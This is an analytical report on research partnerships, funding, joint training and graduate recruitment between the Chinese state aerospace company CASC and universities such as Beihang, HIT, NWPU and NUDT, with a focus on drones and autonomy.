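# CASC's research partnerships with Chinese universities on autonomy and unmanned systems

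## CASC's drone makers and the universities it works with

The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) is a state-owned maker of rockets, satellites, spacecraft, missiles and military drones. It builds the Long March rockets and is a main contractor for China's space programme. CASC pays for research at Chinese universities, runs joint centres with some of them and recruits their graduates. Its partners include four universities with long records in military research: Beihang University in Beijing, Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT), Northwestern Polytechnical University (NWPU) in Xi'an and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha.

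CASC's ties to universities are easy to document, but it is harder to show how many of them concern unmanned systems, meaning vehicles or weapons with no person aboard. It is harder still to show how many concern autonomy, the ability of a system to sense, decide and act without continuous human control. A drone that a pilot steers from the ground over a radio link is unmanned but has little autonomy. Software that would make it more autonomous may come from research on spacecraft or missiles, which also need navigation and control. A university project on navigation or control could therefore serve several of CASC's businesses, and it is often unclear from the project's title which ones.

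### CASC and its academies

The Chinese government created CASC on 1 July 1999 out of the former China Aerospace Corporation. Its sole shareholder is the commission that holds the central government's companies. According to China-US Focus, CASC has eight large research and production complexes, 11 specialised companies, 14 listed companies and 174,000 employees. The staff figure was already current in 2014, so it is only a rough guide to the group's present size.

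CASC's "academies" are large groups of research institutes, factories and companies, not schools. Five of them are relevant to CASC's ties with universities.

| Academy | Full name | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology | Rockets and ballistic missiles |
| Fifth | China Academy of Space Technology | Satellites and spacecraft |
| Eighth | Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology | Rockets, satellites and tactical missiles |
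| Ninth | China Academy of Aerospace Electronics Technology | Electronics, and the Feihong (FH) drones through a subsidiary |
| Eleventh | China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics | Aerodynamics research and the Caihong ("Rainbow", CH) drones |

The Eleventh Academy dates from 1956 and began its CH drone programme in 1999. The Ninth Academy entered the drone business through Aerospace Times Feihong Technology, a company founded in 2018. The First, Fifth and Eighth academies are included mainly because they fund university research. A grant from one of these three links a university to CASC but does not by itself show a link to CASC's drone makers.

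### The drone lines today

Each drone line now has a stealthy jet in flight testing. The Eleventh Academy's CH-7, a large flying wing, appeared as a mock-up at the Zhuhai airshow in 2018 and first flew in December 2025. The academy says further tests have made it a reliable reconnaissance aircraft, according to *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026). A CASC engineer told Zhao that the CH-7 can stay up for 16 hours, find targets for long-range strikes by other weapons and eventually carry munitions itself. State media describe the aircraft at the December 2026 show as a flyable prototype, but Trevithick (2026), in *China's Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow*, could not confirm this from the available images. The number of CH-7s built is unknown.

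According to *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026), the rest of the CH family includes three versions of the propeller-driven CH-9 (for work at sea, air-to-air defence and ground strikes from a distance), two cheap models designed for mass production, two unmanned transport aircraft and two solar-powered drones.

Feihong's best-known aircraft is the FH-97A, a "loyal wingman" drone meant to fly beside crewed fighters. CGTN's *Advanced FH-97A UAV to debut at upcoming Airshow China* (2026) announced that the aircraft itself would make its public debut at the December 2026 show, after a model was displayed at Zhuhai in 2022. Newdick (2026), in *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*, describes what looks like a full-size airframe, considerably different in shape from the 2022 model, and images of it taking off from a runway.

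Most of what CASC has published about the CH-7 and CH-9 concerns airframes, endurance, sensors and weapons. The clearest public sign of an interest in autonomy is Feihong's Hongshan mission management system, which the company first showed in 2024 with coordinated swarm flights. According to *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026), the new version links drones, ground vehicles and surface vessels from different makers. It combines their reconnaissance, simulates the battlefield, drafts strike plans with AI and assesses the results. Feihong planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia about 2,600 kilometres away. The military commentator Song Zhongping told Liang that satellite links add delay, so the remote machines have to make some decisions themselves for the network to respond in time.

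Much of Liang's account goes back to *China Space News*, a CASC-owned newspaper, and the claim that Hongshan matches foreign systems is Feihong's own. The account is better evidence of what CASC wants to build than of what works. It still helps in judging university ties because it lists the research problems CASC's drone makers have: coordination among many machines, shared sensing, planning, and control over poor communication links.

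### CASC and CASIC

The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a separate state company with almost the same name, came out of the same 1999 split as CASC. New Space Economy's *China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation* (2025) describes the split as a way to keep some competition between two state-owned groups. CASIC concentrates on missiles but also makes drones, including the WJ-700.

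The short Chinese names of CASC and CASIC differ by a single character. CASC's uses *keji* (science and technology), and CASIC's uses *kegong* (science and industry). The English names differ by one word, and translators often pick the wrong one or shorten both names to "China Aerospace". The numbering of the academies also overlaps. Each company has a Fourth Academy, for instance, so even a correctly translated "Fourth Academy" can be attributed to the wrong company.

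Confusing CASC with CASIC matters because both companies work with the same universities on similar subjects. A translation error can attribute one company's joint laboratory or graduate recruits to the other. The safest check is the original Chinese name. If that isn't available, a specific institute or product usually identifies the company. CASC makes the CH and FH drones, and CASIC makes the WJ series.

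### The four universities and who runs them

Beihang, HIT and NWPU answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also houses the agency that oversees China's defence industry. NUDT is a military university that trains officers and does research for the armed forces. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Unlike the other three, NUDT is therefore part of CASC's main military customer.

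Because neither the ministry nor the commission owns CASC, it has to connect with the four universities through agreements, grants, contracts, shared laboratories and people. Some of these links can be traced in public sources.

Beihang, HIT and NWPU also belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a common name for the seven universities under the industry ministry. The other four are Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven are formally civilian, but they do a great deal of military research and many of their graduates go to defence companies. NUDT is the most military of the four universities discussed here but is not one of the seven, so statistics on the Seven Sons exclude it.

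Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state's policy of sharing technology, people, facilities and money between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. The policy encourages civilian universities to take on defence work and defence companies to draw on civilian research. Its existence cannot prove that a particular project is military, although writers sometimes cite it as if it did. It explains less about defence research at the Seven Sons than at ordinary universities, because the Seven Sons were doing such research decades before the policy had its present name.

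Defence key laboratories are better evidence, because the state designates each one for military research. A university or a company institute may host one, or the two may share it. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute and BluePath Labs produced a directory of these laboratories, the *PRC Defense S&T Key Lab Directory* (2022). It dates the network to 1991 and describes the laboratories as the highest level of China's defence laboratory system and the best funded. A laboratory shared by CASC and a university would be a strong sign of joint military work, and its field would narrow down the subject of that work.

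The title "key laboratory" on its own means much less, since ministries and cities have their own networks of key laboratories. For example, Beihang has a key laboratory for intelligent unmanned flight systems, which the industry ministry approved in 2016 as one of its own. Its subject is directly relevant here, but its title doesn't show that it has military funding or that CASC is involved.

### How universities came to build drones

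Universities matter to Chinese drones because three of them designed and built many of the early ones and delivered them to the armed forces. Beihang copied the Firebee, a jet-powered reconnaissance drone that the United States flew over China during the Vietnam War, and the copy entered Chinese service as the WZ-5. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics developed versions of the Changkong-1, a jet used as a practice target. NWPU made the ASN series, small propeller drones for target practice and battlefield reconnaissance.

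According to Beihang University's *Institute of Unmanned Systems*, Beihang founded its drone institute on 4 December 1978 on the instructions of the Third Ministry of Machine-Building, which was then responsible for aircraft. The institute could draw on the university's aerospace, control, electronics and computing departments, and it developed two drone systems that won top national science prizes. In June 2016 Beihang separated design research from manufacturing. The institute kept the research and took its present name, while a new company took over prototypes and production.

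By then state companies had their own drone lines. CASC had been developing the CH series since 1999, and the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the main state aircraft maker, had its Wing Loong drones. State groups also bought into drone companies that the universities had built. Defense One (2025) reports that the arms maker NORINCO gained a majority stake in a Beihang drone manufacturer under a 2023 agreement.

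The universities kept the research and the teaching, and both have moved towards autonomy. Beihang University's institute has 67 permanent staff and a laboratory for simulating swarms. In September 2023 the state approved unmanned systems as a degree discipline there, and the first graduate students entered in 2024. They can specialise in autonomous systems, multi-domain unmanned systems, intelligent control or collaborative sensing. These fields are close to what a system like Hongshan needs, but the institute's profile does not name CASC as a partner, and such skills are just as useful to AVIC, NORINCO or a private drone company.

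Defense One reports that Beihang, NWPU and the Nanjing aeronautics university receive extensive funding from the big state defence companies and work with them on drone research, testing and development. One of its examples is a strategic cooperation agreement between Beihang and CASC. Agreements of this type can cover anything from rocket engines to recruitment, so the existence of this one does not show that it covers drones.

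### The public evidence

Evidence on these ties comes from several sources, including announcements by CASC and the universities of agreements, funds and joint centres. These announcements are usually reliable about whether something exists and who signed it, but much less reliable about what came of it, since both parties have reason to make a signing sound important. Outside analysts also compile profiles of the universities, mostly from Chinese-language sources. These analysts are more sceptical, but they depend on what those sources disclose and can repeat any confusion between CASC and CASIC.

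Employment figures show how many graduates joined CASC, but often omit their academy and job. Knowing the academy would not be enough to identify drone work, because an engineer who joins the Eleventh Academy may work on drones or in a wind tunnel for rockets.

Public records omit classified work, and the projects most likely to be secret are those closest to a weapon in service, such as control software for a combat drone or the rules by which a swarm divides up its targets. The records therefore lean towards basic research, civilian uses and older technology. A clear record of joint work on autonomy is good evidence that such work exists, but where little is on record, CASC and a university may either do little together in the field or not publish what they do.

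## Research funds and joint centres, as CASC and the universities describe them

CASC described its work with universities in a July 2016 slide presentation, *发挥协同创新优势、共铸校企合作未来* (roughly, "using joint innovation to build the future of university–company cooperation"). The slides, hosted on the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a national advisory body, cover research funds, shared research bodies and the joint training of students. They are ten years old and promotional, but they give sums of money and numbers of projects, which announcements of new agreements usually leave out.

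### Four funds for university research

CASC's head office runs one of the four funds. The other three belong to the First Academy (launch vehicles), the Fifth (satellites) and the Eighth (Shanghai). Universities apply for projects in fields where they are strong, and CASC asks them for new concepts, principles, methods and technologies. The averages in the last column are calculated from CASC's totals up to 2016.

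| Fund | Founded | Universities | Projects | Total (million yuan) | Average per project (yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CASC head office | 2007 | 14 | 568 | 99.74 | 176,000 |
| First Academy | 2011 | 16 | 105 | 11.70 | 111,000 |
| Fifth Academy | 2006 | 35 | 427 | 55.00 | 129,000 |
| Eighth Academy (Shanghai) | 2012 | 21 | 328 | 45.00 | 137,000 |
| All four | | | 1,428 | 211.44 | 148,000 |

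Many universities drew on more than one fund, since CASC puts the number across all four at a little over 30.

The average project received about 148,000 yuan, or roughly 22,000 US dollars at the exchange rate of the time. That might support one or two graduate students for a year, with some computing time and a few parts for a test bench. It could pay for a theoretical study or an algorithm tested in simulation, but it was far too little for a military aircraft or a programme of flight tests.

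CASC says the funds helped it and the universities learn about each other's needs and abilities, develop ideas for further cooperation, form joint teams, and apply for larger research projects. A grant from one of these funds is therefore better evidence of early exploration than of work on a particular weapon.

Small grants could still matter for autonomy. Airframes and engines are expensive to develop, but work on planning routes or keeping a formation together can begin with mathematics and a simulation. A grant of 148,000 yuan would cover much more of that work. The slides don't list project titles, so we can't count how many of the 1,428 projects were of this kind.

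None of the four funds belongs to the Ninth or Eleventh Academy, the two that make CASC's drones. The First, Fifth and Eighth Academies provided just over half of the money, and head office provided the rest. The head-office fund may have supported some drone research, and the drone makers may have paid universities through ordinary contracts, but nothing in the table suggests that drones were a priority of CASC's university funding in those years.

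### The joint centre with Harbin Institute of Technology

By 2016, CASC and its subsidiaries had also set up 35 joint research bodies with Chinese universities and 16 with universities abroad. CASC names only a few. The Chinese partnerships it names are in advanced manufacturing, satellite navigation and aerospace electronics. The foreign ones include a Sino-British laboratory for advanced control technology and a Sino-Italian one for product development.

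The slides describe one partnership at length, a centre that CASC built up with HIT in four steps:

- In 2008 the two decided to put 20 million yuan a year into a joint technology innovation centre. CASC wanted it to make up for a shortage of basic and frontier research that the company could draw on later.
- In June 2010 they set up an institute for aerospace science and technology innovation, which brought several disciplines and research teams together with the engineers who would use their results.
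- In September 2012 they joined with other Chinese universities to form the Collaborative Innovation Centre for Astronautical Science and Technology.
- In May 2013 the centre became one of the first 14 that the Ministry of Education recognised under its "2011 Plan", a programme to support research across institutions.

Wenhui Daily (2013) reports that the 14 recognised centres were chosen from 176 applications after three rounds of expert review. Under the plan, state money went to joint centres rather than to single universities. A university led each centre, with research institutes and companies as partners. This was a civilian programme for higher education that also supported work on subjects such as culture and regional development, so selection shows a centre's high standing but doesn't show that it had a military purpose.

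CASC says it put 15 million yuan a year into the centre, 60 million in total, and that HIT added 40 million. The 60 million amounts to four years of payments, so it probably covers only the period since the 2012 expansion and leaves out what the partners spent between 2008 and then. The 60 million still equals more than a quarter of what all four funds had paid out since 2006. One year of CASC's contribution would have covered about 100 average grants.

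The centre runs research in two ways. For large engineering tasks, CASC appoints a programme commander, who manages schedules, people and money, and the university appoints a chief designer, who is responsible for the technical work. Chinese space programmes usually divide responsibility between these two roles. In basic and frontier research, individual investigators lead their own groups.

Engineering tasks are meant to raise questions for basic research, and the results are meant to go back into the engineering. The centre also holds yearly meetings to match HIT's research to CASC's needs. This is much closer cooperation than a small grant would involve, and it gives CASC a regular say in what the university studies. Elsewhere in the slides, CASC says that joint projects steer academics' research fields towards the needs of the space industry.

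CASC says the centre had solved more than 50 key technical problems by 2016 and brought the company several billion yuan of new work. The slides don't list the problems or explain how CASC calculated that sum, so both claims are hard to assess. The centre's best-documented result is a large test facility in Harbin, which HIT and CASC argued for through the centre.

The facility simulates conditions in space, such as radiation, plasma and extreme temperatures, so that engineers can test materials and components on the ground. According to Harbin Institute of Technology's *National Mega-science Project* (2025), the government's planning commission approved it in 2015, construction began in 2017, and it passed its national acceptance review in February 2024 after an investment of nearly 2 billion yuan. The same source reports that it has since served more than 150 users and tested over 1,000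 types of aerospace component. Xinhua's *China's first home-grown ground simulation space station passes acceptance review* (2024) names HIT and CASC as its developers.

Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT) and CASC have also worked together on spacecraft more recently. HIT's *HIT-developed Shijian 26 satellite launched into orbit* (2025) lists a subsidiary of the Fifth Academy among the satellite's joint developers. It is less clear whether the centre still has its own budget and teams, because HIT and CASC could have built the facility and the satellite together either way.

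In November 2025, Harbin Institute of Technology agreed to set up a School of Aerospace with the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), which makes airliners. The school is newer than the centre but is a separate venture, not its successor.

### What the 2016 slides leave out

The text of the presentation mentions no drone project. Its two detailed examples of joint research are a rubidium atomic clock for satellites, developed with Peking University, and a large, thin-walled gas cylinder, developed with HIT. The clock had been tested in orbit, and the cylinder had been used in ground tests for several early-stage systems that CASC does not identify.

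The slides also cover the four universities unevenly. HIT has the centre and one of the two examples, Beihang and NWPU appear only in connection with scholarships and joint training, and NUDT does not appear.

The presentation may have left out drones for several reasons. CASC was already selling its CH drones in 2016, but it was describing its university work in public and had good reason to choose safe examples. The Feihong drone company did not yet exist. NUDT, as a military university, may have dealt with CASC through channels that a presentation on company–university cooperation would not cover. The omissions are therefore weak evidence that no such work took place, but they make the presentation's totals unusable as a measure of CASC's research on unmanned systems.

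### Agreements and talks since 2016

Beihang and CASC signed a "comprehensive strategic cooperation agreement" on 3 December 2018. *Beihang Signs Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation Agreement with CASC* (Zhao, 2018) reports that CASC's chairman spoke of working together on basic research, technology and engineering applications. The published terms are general, covering closer coordination, shared resources and better aerospace technology. They include no budget or list of projects and do not mention drones.

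During the visit that accompanied the signing, CASC's delegation toured a spacecraft design laboratory, a virtual-reality laboratory and the institute for unmanned systems at Beihang. The institute's inclusion suggests that CASC or Beihang had some interest in working together on unmanned systems, though a tour involves far less commitment than a joint project.

Another Beihang event, on 18 January 2026, dealt much more directly with autonomy. Beihang University's *Beihang launches pioneering "Aerospace Bionic Intelligence" project, establishes dedicated research institute* (2026) describes a project to develop intelligence modelled on living things for unmanned equipment in the air, in space, on land, at sea and under water. The university opened an institute for the project and a Beijing city laboratory for bionic intelligence in unmanned systems. Beihang's party secretary was open about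 the project's military aim, saying that the work should build new "combat capabilities".

CASC's documented role in this is small. Representatives of its Fifth Academy attended the launch, as did people from the state shipbuilder, the national science foundation and three other universities. Beihang does not name the academy as a funder or partner. Spacecraft also need autonomy, so the academy would have reason to follow such research even if it had no interest in drones.

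Other recent contacts are mainly about space. On 26 February 2026, leaders of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA) visited CASC's Shanghai academy to plan cooperation for 2026 to 2030. According to the university's *NUAA, Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology plan deeper cooperation* (2026), the two already work together on spacecraft design and propulsion and have set up several research platforms. The academy's party secretary hoped for more work on space technology and space energy. The university's account does not mention drones, although NUAA has been developing them for decades.

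Harbin Engineering University's *ZHANG Bing, Vice President of CALT, Visits HEU to Deepen Strategic Cooperation* (2025) describes a similar meeting with CASC's First Academy in December 2025 about research, talent training and shared platforms.

A planned joint laboratory in Hong Kong has a more relevant subject, intelligent systems. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) announced it as part of a research agreement with China Aerospace International Holdings, a listed subsidiary of CASC. The laboratory's topics include robot design and control, vibration control, sensing, and structural monitoring. The university says the work is for aerospace engineering and marketable products, and doesn't mention drones. The announcement is undated and describes the laboratory as a plan, so it doesn't show that such work has increased recently or that the laboratory is operating.

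The universities also have many other partners, so CASC is only one possible sponsor of their research on autonomous drones. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, added HIT's joint school with COMAC in the 2026 updates to its database of Chinese defence universities. The page for these updates, *The 2025 expansion*, also lists an agreement between NUDT's graduate school and a college of the state nuclear company.

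### What outsiders conclude from these ties

ASPI launched the database, the China Defence Universities Tracker, in 2019 and expanded it in September 2025 to cover more than 180 institutions. When it announced the expansion, ASPI reported that dozens of China's top universities had deepened their research partnerships with state-owned defence manufacturers. It saw a greater risk that foreign work with these universities would help China's military, and gave this as a reason for updating its risk ratings. The announcement does not break the finding down by company or subject, so it does not show how much of the change involves CASC or drones.

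*The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024) provides some separate support for the general trend. It cites Chinese research that found a steady rise in joint patents between the Seven Sons and the defence industry, especially since 2010. A joint patent is firmer evidence than a cooperation agreement because the partners must have produced something specific enough to claim.

ASPI rates institutions from low to very high risk by how close they are to China's military and security services. Its analysts consider factors such as the number of defence laboratories and defence research topics, how closely the institution works with the defence industry, which government body oversees it and any known espionage. ASPI rates HIT as very high risk and says it holds top-secret security credentials. Peking University, CASC's partner on the satellite clock, is rated high risk and has secret-level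 credentials. Such credentials are fairly common. According to Murphy, more than 150 Chinese universities are cleared for confidential weapons work.

The ratings help foreign universities decide which proposals to examine closely, but they are less useful for studying CASC. Partnerships with defence companies raise a rating, so citing the rating as further proof of those partnerships counts the same evidence twice. ASPI says that the tracker is "not a blacklist" and that its entries may be incomplete. The US State Department helped to fund the 2019 launch, which is a reason to check the underlying sources. These are mostly Chinese-language pages from universities and government agencies, and some have disappeared since ASPI first cited them.

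The US also applies export controls to individual institutions. All of the Seven Sons were on the Commerce Department's Entity List when Murphy wrote in November 2024, which meant exporters needed a licence to send them specified goods or technology. In May 2020 a presidential proclamation suspended visas for many Chinese students and researchers with links to institutions that support military-civil fusion, though it exempted undergraduates. The proclamation let the Secretary of State decide whom it covered, and Murphy cites Georgetown University research that concluded the Seven Sons were probably included.

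Murphy accepts that working with the Seven Sons carries a heightened risk but argues against ruling it out. He thinks universities should consider the particular project, the people involved and the field of study, because some research has nothing to do with defence and some produces results that everyone can use. He also says a blanket ban would deprive American universities of talent and access to good science. He surveyed English-language publications from 2013 to 2022 and found that the Seven Sons publish in a broad range of fields, with large outputs in materials science, applied physics and telecommunications as well as in automation and control.

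The case for judging the whole institution is that outsiders cannot see all of its work or how that work is used. Secret projects do not appear in publication databases, as Murphy acknowledges, and a foreign partner has little means of knowing where a result goes after a project ends. A project can look harmless in every detail the partner can check and still help a weapons programme at the same university.

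The best-known product of CASC's centre with HIT is a space simulator that is open to foreign users. HIT's military links alone are not evidence that the centre was building drones. But the centre's management system is designed to move results from basic research into CASC's engineering programmes, so a study of control theory there could have begun with no military purpose and acquired one later under the same title.

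## Student funding, joint training and graduate hiring

CASC funds students as well as research, and some of those students later become its engineers. A student might hold a CASC scholarship, write a thesis with a CASC engineer as second supervisor and meet the company's recruiters at a campus job fair. Public sources cover each step but rarely show the same person moving from one to the next.

### Scholarships and student aid

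CASC's 2016 slides describe a scholarship scheme and a student aid plan. The company began offering the scholarships during the 2006–2010 five-year plan and gave them at 30 universities, including Beihang, HIT and NWPU. The aid plan covered the Seven Sons, the seven universities that once answered to the state commission for the defence industry. About 1,200 students a year received aid, or roughly 170 per university if CASC spread the places evenly.

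CASC credits the money with making students prouder of working in the space industry and drawing many good graduates into it. The slides don't list the size of the awards, the number of recipients who later joined, or any obligation to work for CASC afterwards.

A company can make itself known to the best students in a department for little money. According to Northwestern Polytechnical University (2024), an institute of the China Electronics Technology Group, another state company, funded 16 scholarships a year there from 2022 to 2024, each worth 8,000 yuan (about 1,100 US dollars). They went to graduate students in automation, electronics, aeronautics and astronautics, and applicants generally had to rank in the top 15% of their subject. The scheme cost 128,000 yuan a year, less than the average grant from CASC's research funds.

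### Joint supervision

CASC and its partner universities set up a committee to guide graduate education, and company experts joined university teachers in advising students. The company was also promoting a two-supervisor system, in which a university academic supervises the student as usual and a CASC engineer senior enough to lead whole projects takes charge of practical engineering training. CASC says graduates trained this way needed much less time to settle into its institutes. It doesn't say how many students had two supervisors, so the system may have covered only a minority.

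Joint training was small in scale. In the five years to 2016, CASC and the universities jointly trained just over 160 master's graduates, doctoral graduates and postdoctoral researchers, or about 32 a year across the whole company. Some of them may already have worked for CASC, since the slides present joint degrees partly as a way to improve its own researchers' scientific knowledge.

More than 3,000 CASC employees also enrolled in university degree courses, nearly 19 times as many people as were on the joint programmes. Educating existing employees was therefore the universities' largest documented role in CASC's training.

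### Doctoral places inside CASC

Several CASC institutes award their own degrees. CASC's catalogue of doctoral places for 2025, *2025年攻读博士学位研究生招生专业目录* (2024), lists about 81 places, counting duplicates once. The Eighth Academy does not appear in it.

| Part of CASC | Places | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth Academy | 35 | Spacecraft design and control, electronics, vacuum physics |
| First Academy | 14 | Vehicle design, guidance, trajectory and mission planning |
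| Ninth Academy | 12 | Computers and chips, inertial navigation, radar, autonomous systems |
| Eleventh Academy | 6 | Mechanics |
| Propulsion academy | 5 | Rocket engines |
| Systems science academy | 5 | Modelling, information and knowledge management |
| Innovation academy | 4 | Vehicle design with AI, structures, electronics |

The Eleventh Academy's places are all in mechanics, which could mean the airflow around a CH drone or a returning spacecraft. The Ninth Academy has only one place with autonomy in its title, in "intelligent autonomous systems" at the Beijing Institute of Aerospace Control Instruments, which specialises in inertial navigation and also develops unmanned boats. The innovation academy has two places in vehicle design with AI. The syllabus for its AI examination includes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and a version for several machines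 acting together. That would be useful preparation for work on drone swarms, but the academy covers new space technology in general.

The Fifth Academy provides more of CASC's doctoral training in autonomy than either drone maker, so a CASC doctorate in autonomy is more likely to concern satellites than drones. The academy's eight places in control engineering cover subjects such as intelligent spacecraft control and autonomous rendezvous and docking, in which two spacecraft find each other and join without human steering.

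The Ninth Academy's telemetry institute, which works on radio links, sensors and radar, has long trained graduate students jointly with Xidian University in Xi'an, NUDT, Beihang, HIT and others. Students take courses at a university in their first year and return to the institute in the second for thesis research. One of the academy's chip institutes also trains students with Beihang. These arrangements connect the universities to the academy that owns the Feihong drone company, but the training is not necessarily for drone work, because satellites and missiles need the same radio links and chips.

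CASC's First Academy charges no tuition and pays doctoral students at least 5,000 yuan a month. It makes staying after graduation attractive by giving its own graduates priority for jobs and arranging Beijing household registration (*hukou*) for those it hires. Registration gives them access to the city's schools and other public services.

### Joint classes for engineers

Under a state programme for "excellent engineers", universities and companies train graduate students together. HIT's College of Excellent Engineers planned a 2024 class of 20 master's students in flight vehicle guidance and control. Students take courses at HIT for a year, then move to the company for practical work and a thesis, with one supervisor from HIT and one from the company. The company offers scholarships and gives good graduates priority for jobs. Students who drop out of the class have to leave the university.

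This is much closer to a direct route into a weapons company than a scholarship is, and guidance and control are central to autonomy. But the partners are three units of CASIC's Fourth Academy, not units of CASC.

HIT's list of nominations for provincial teaching awards, *2025年省高等教育（研究生）教学成果奖拟推荐成果评审结果*, includes a scheme to train master's and doctoral engineers in aerospace propulsion jointly with companies. CASC would be an obvious partner because it has an academy for rocket engines, but the list does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether CASC takes part.

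### The graduates of 2019

Most students who join a defence company do so through ordinary recruitment, so employment figures cover many more people than the joint programmes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2019 employment data from 45 elite Chinese universities, along with Ministry of Education documents on training projects that universities ran with private companies.

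CSET found that state defence companies had directly hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of the universities, and that three quarters of their recruits, which would be about 4,500 people, came from the Seven Sons. If all seven were among the 29, each supplied about 640 recruits on average, compared with about 70 from each of the other 22.

The proportion of students this represents is harder to estimate. Beihang's *2019年毕业生就业质量报告* (2019 graduate employment report) lists 6,573 graduates. If Beihang had supplied the average of 640 recruits, about 10% of its graduates would have joined state defence companies.

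However, many of those 6,573 were not looking for a job, because most new bachelor's graduates continue studying. In *China Space Talent*, a study for the US government, Balakrishnan, Han and colleagues (2023) analysed employment reports from 15 leading universities, including Beihang, HIT and NWPU. They found that 28% of bachelor's graduates went straight into work, compared with 82% of master's and 92% of doctoral graduates. At those rates, about 3,700 of Beihang's 2019 graduates would have taken jobs, and 640 recruits would be 17% of them. These are illustrations, not Beihang's real hiring figures, but they show how much the percentage depends on whether it is of all graduates or only of those who found work.

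Defence companies hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees, according to CSET, partly because of who was available. Roughly 9,900 master's graduates of the 15 universities went to state-owned companies of all kinds, compared with 3,400 bachelor's and 1,200 doctoral graduates, based on percentages from Balakrishnan and colleagues. People with doctorates more often went to universities and research institutes.

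The categories in employment reports also make CASC recruits harder to count. Some parts of CASC, including its innovation academy, are legally public institutions rather than companies. A university might therefore record a graduate who joined one of them under "scientific research" instead of state-owned companies.

CSET's total of 6,000 covers all the state defence groups, including those that build ships, aircraft, ground weapons and nuclear equipment, so CASC hired only some of these people. The figures are also seven years old, and the universities have grown since then. Beihang awarded 4,225 master's degrees and 820 doctorates in 2024 (Han, 2024, *Beihang Holds Commencement Ceremony for 2024 Graduates*), up from 2,907 and 471 in 2019, while the number of bachelor's degrees hardly changed. The number of graduates with the higher degrees that defence companies prefer thus grew by about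 half, but Han does not report where the graduates went to work.

### The skills CASC looks for

CASC and CASIC recruit heavily at university job fairs. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that nearly all the leading universities reported visits from both companies. They identified 81 of the companies' subsidiaries that recruited at fairs, 55 of which specified the degree subjects they wanted.

| Subject | Subsidiaries asking for it (of 55) |
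| --- | --- |
| Computer science | 31 |
| Software engineering | 26 |
| Mechanical engineering | 25 |
| Electrical engineering | 21 |
| Control science and engineering | 20 |
| Aerospace science and technology | 18 |
| Automation | 14 |

The demand for programmers and control engineers fits CASC's needs for a system like Hongshan, but any maker of rockets or satellites needs them too. The list also combines CASC with CASIC. The subjects requested included accounting and Marxist theory, so some of the advertisements were for office jobs.

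The subsidiary that hires a graduate, such as Feihong, would be a better clue to drone work than the graduate's degree subject, but hiring totals for CASC or the whole defence industry do not identify the subsidiary.

Pay is also part of CASC's appeal. An online article used by Balakrishnan and colleagues listed starting packages for master's graduates of 190,000 to 240,000 yuan a year in the Ninth Academy and 250,000 yuan (about 37,000 US dollars) in the Fifth. One institute in the Eighth Academy advertised a one-bedroom flat for recruits with a master's degree and a two-bedroom flat for those with a doctorate. The salary list is not fully reliable, since it includes a "CASC 2nd Academy" that Balakrishnan and colleagues correctly place in CASIC elsewhere in their study.

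American technology companies, like CASC, shaped what these students learned. In 2018 and 2019, 13 of them set up training programmes with the Seven Sons, according to CSET, mainly to train teachers and develop courses in machine learning, big data and chip design. CSET lists Google, Intel and Microsoft among the companies whose Chinese subsidiaries or joint ventures worked with the seven universities. A student could have taken a machine learning course that an American company helped to design and then joined CASC.

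### NUDT

Many NUDT students are already in the armed forces and go on to military posts, so they never enter the job market where CASC competes for Beihang or HIT graduates. A low number of CASC recruits from NUDT would therefore not mean weak ties between the two.

There is also much less public information about NUDT. Balakrishnan and colleagues chose it as one of ten universities with strong space departments, but found no public staff profiles to analyse. It is not among the 15 universities whose employment reports they used either.

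Some senior people at CASC studied at NUDT. Zhang Zhongyang, a former general manager of the company, studied aerodynamics there and started work in the space industry in 1992. Zhu Guangsheng, a rocket engineer, graduated in 1989 and joined an institute of what is now CASC's First Academy. Both were assigned to their first jobs more than 30 years ago, so their careers are weak evidence of how many of today's graduates join CASC.

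The courses that NUDT teaches for the Ninth Academy's telemetry institute are better evidence of a current tie. CASC's catalogue shows another small tie, as the First Academy's reading lists for its doctoral entrance exams include textbooks from NUDT's press on the flight of long-range rockets and on guiding vehicles as they re-enter the atmosphere. Both subjects belong to CASC's rocket and missile business.
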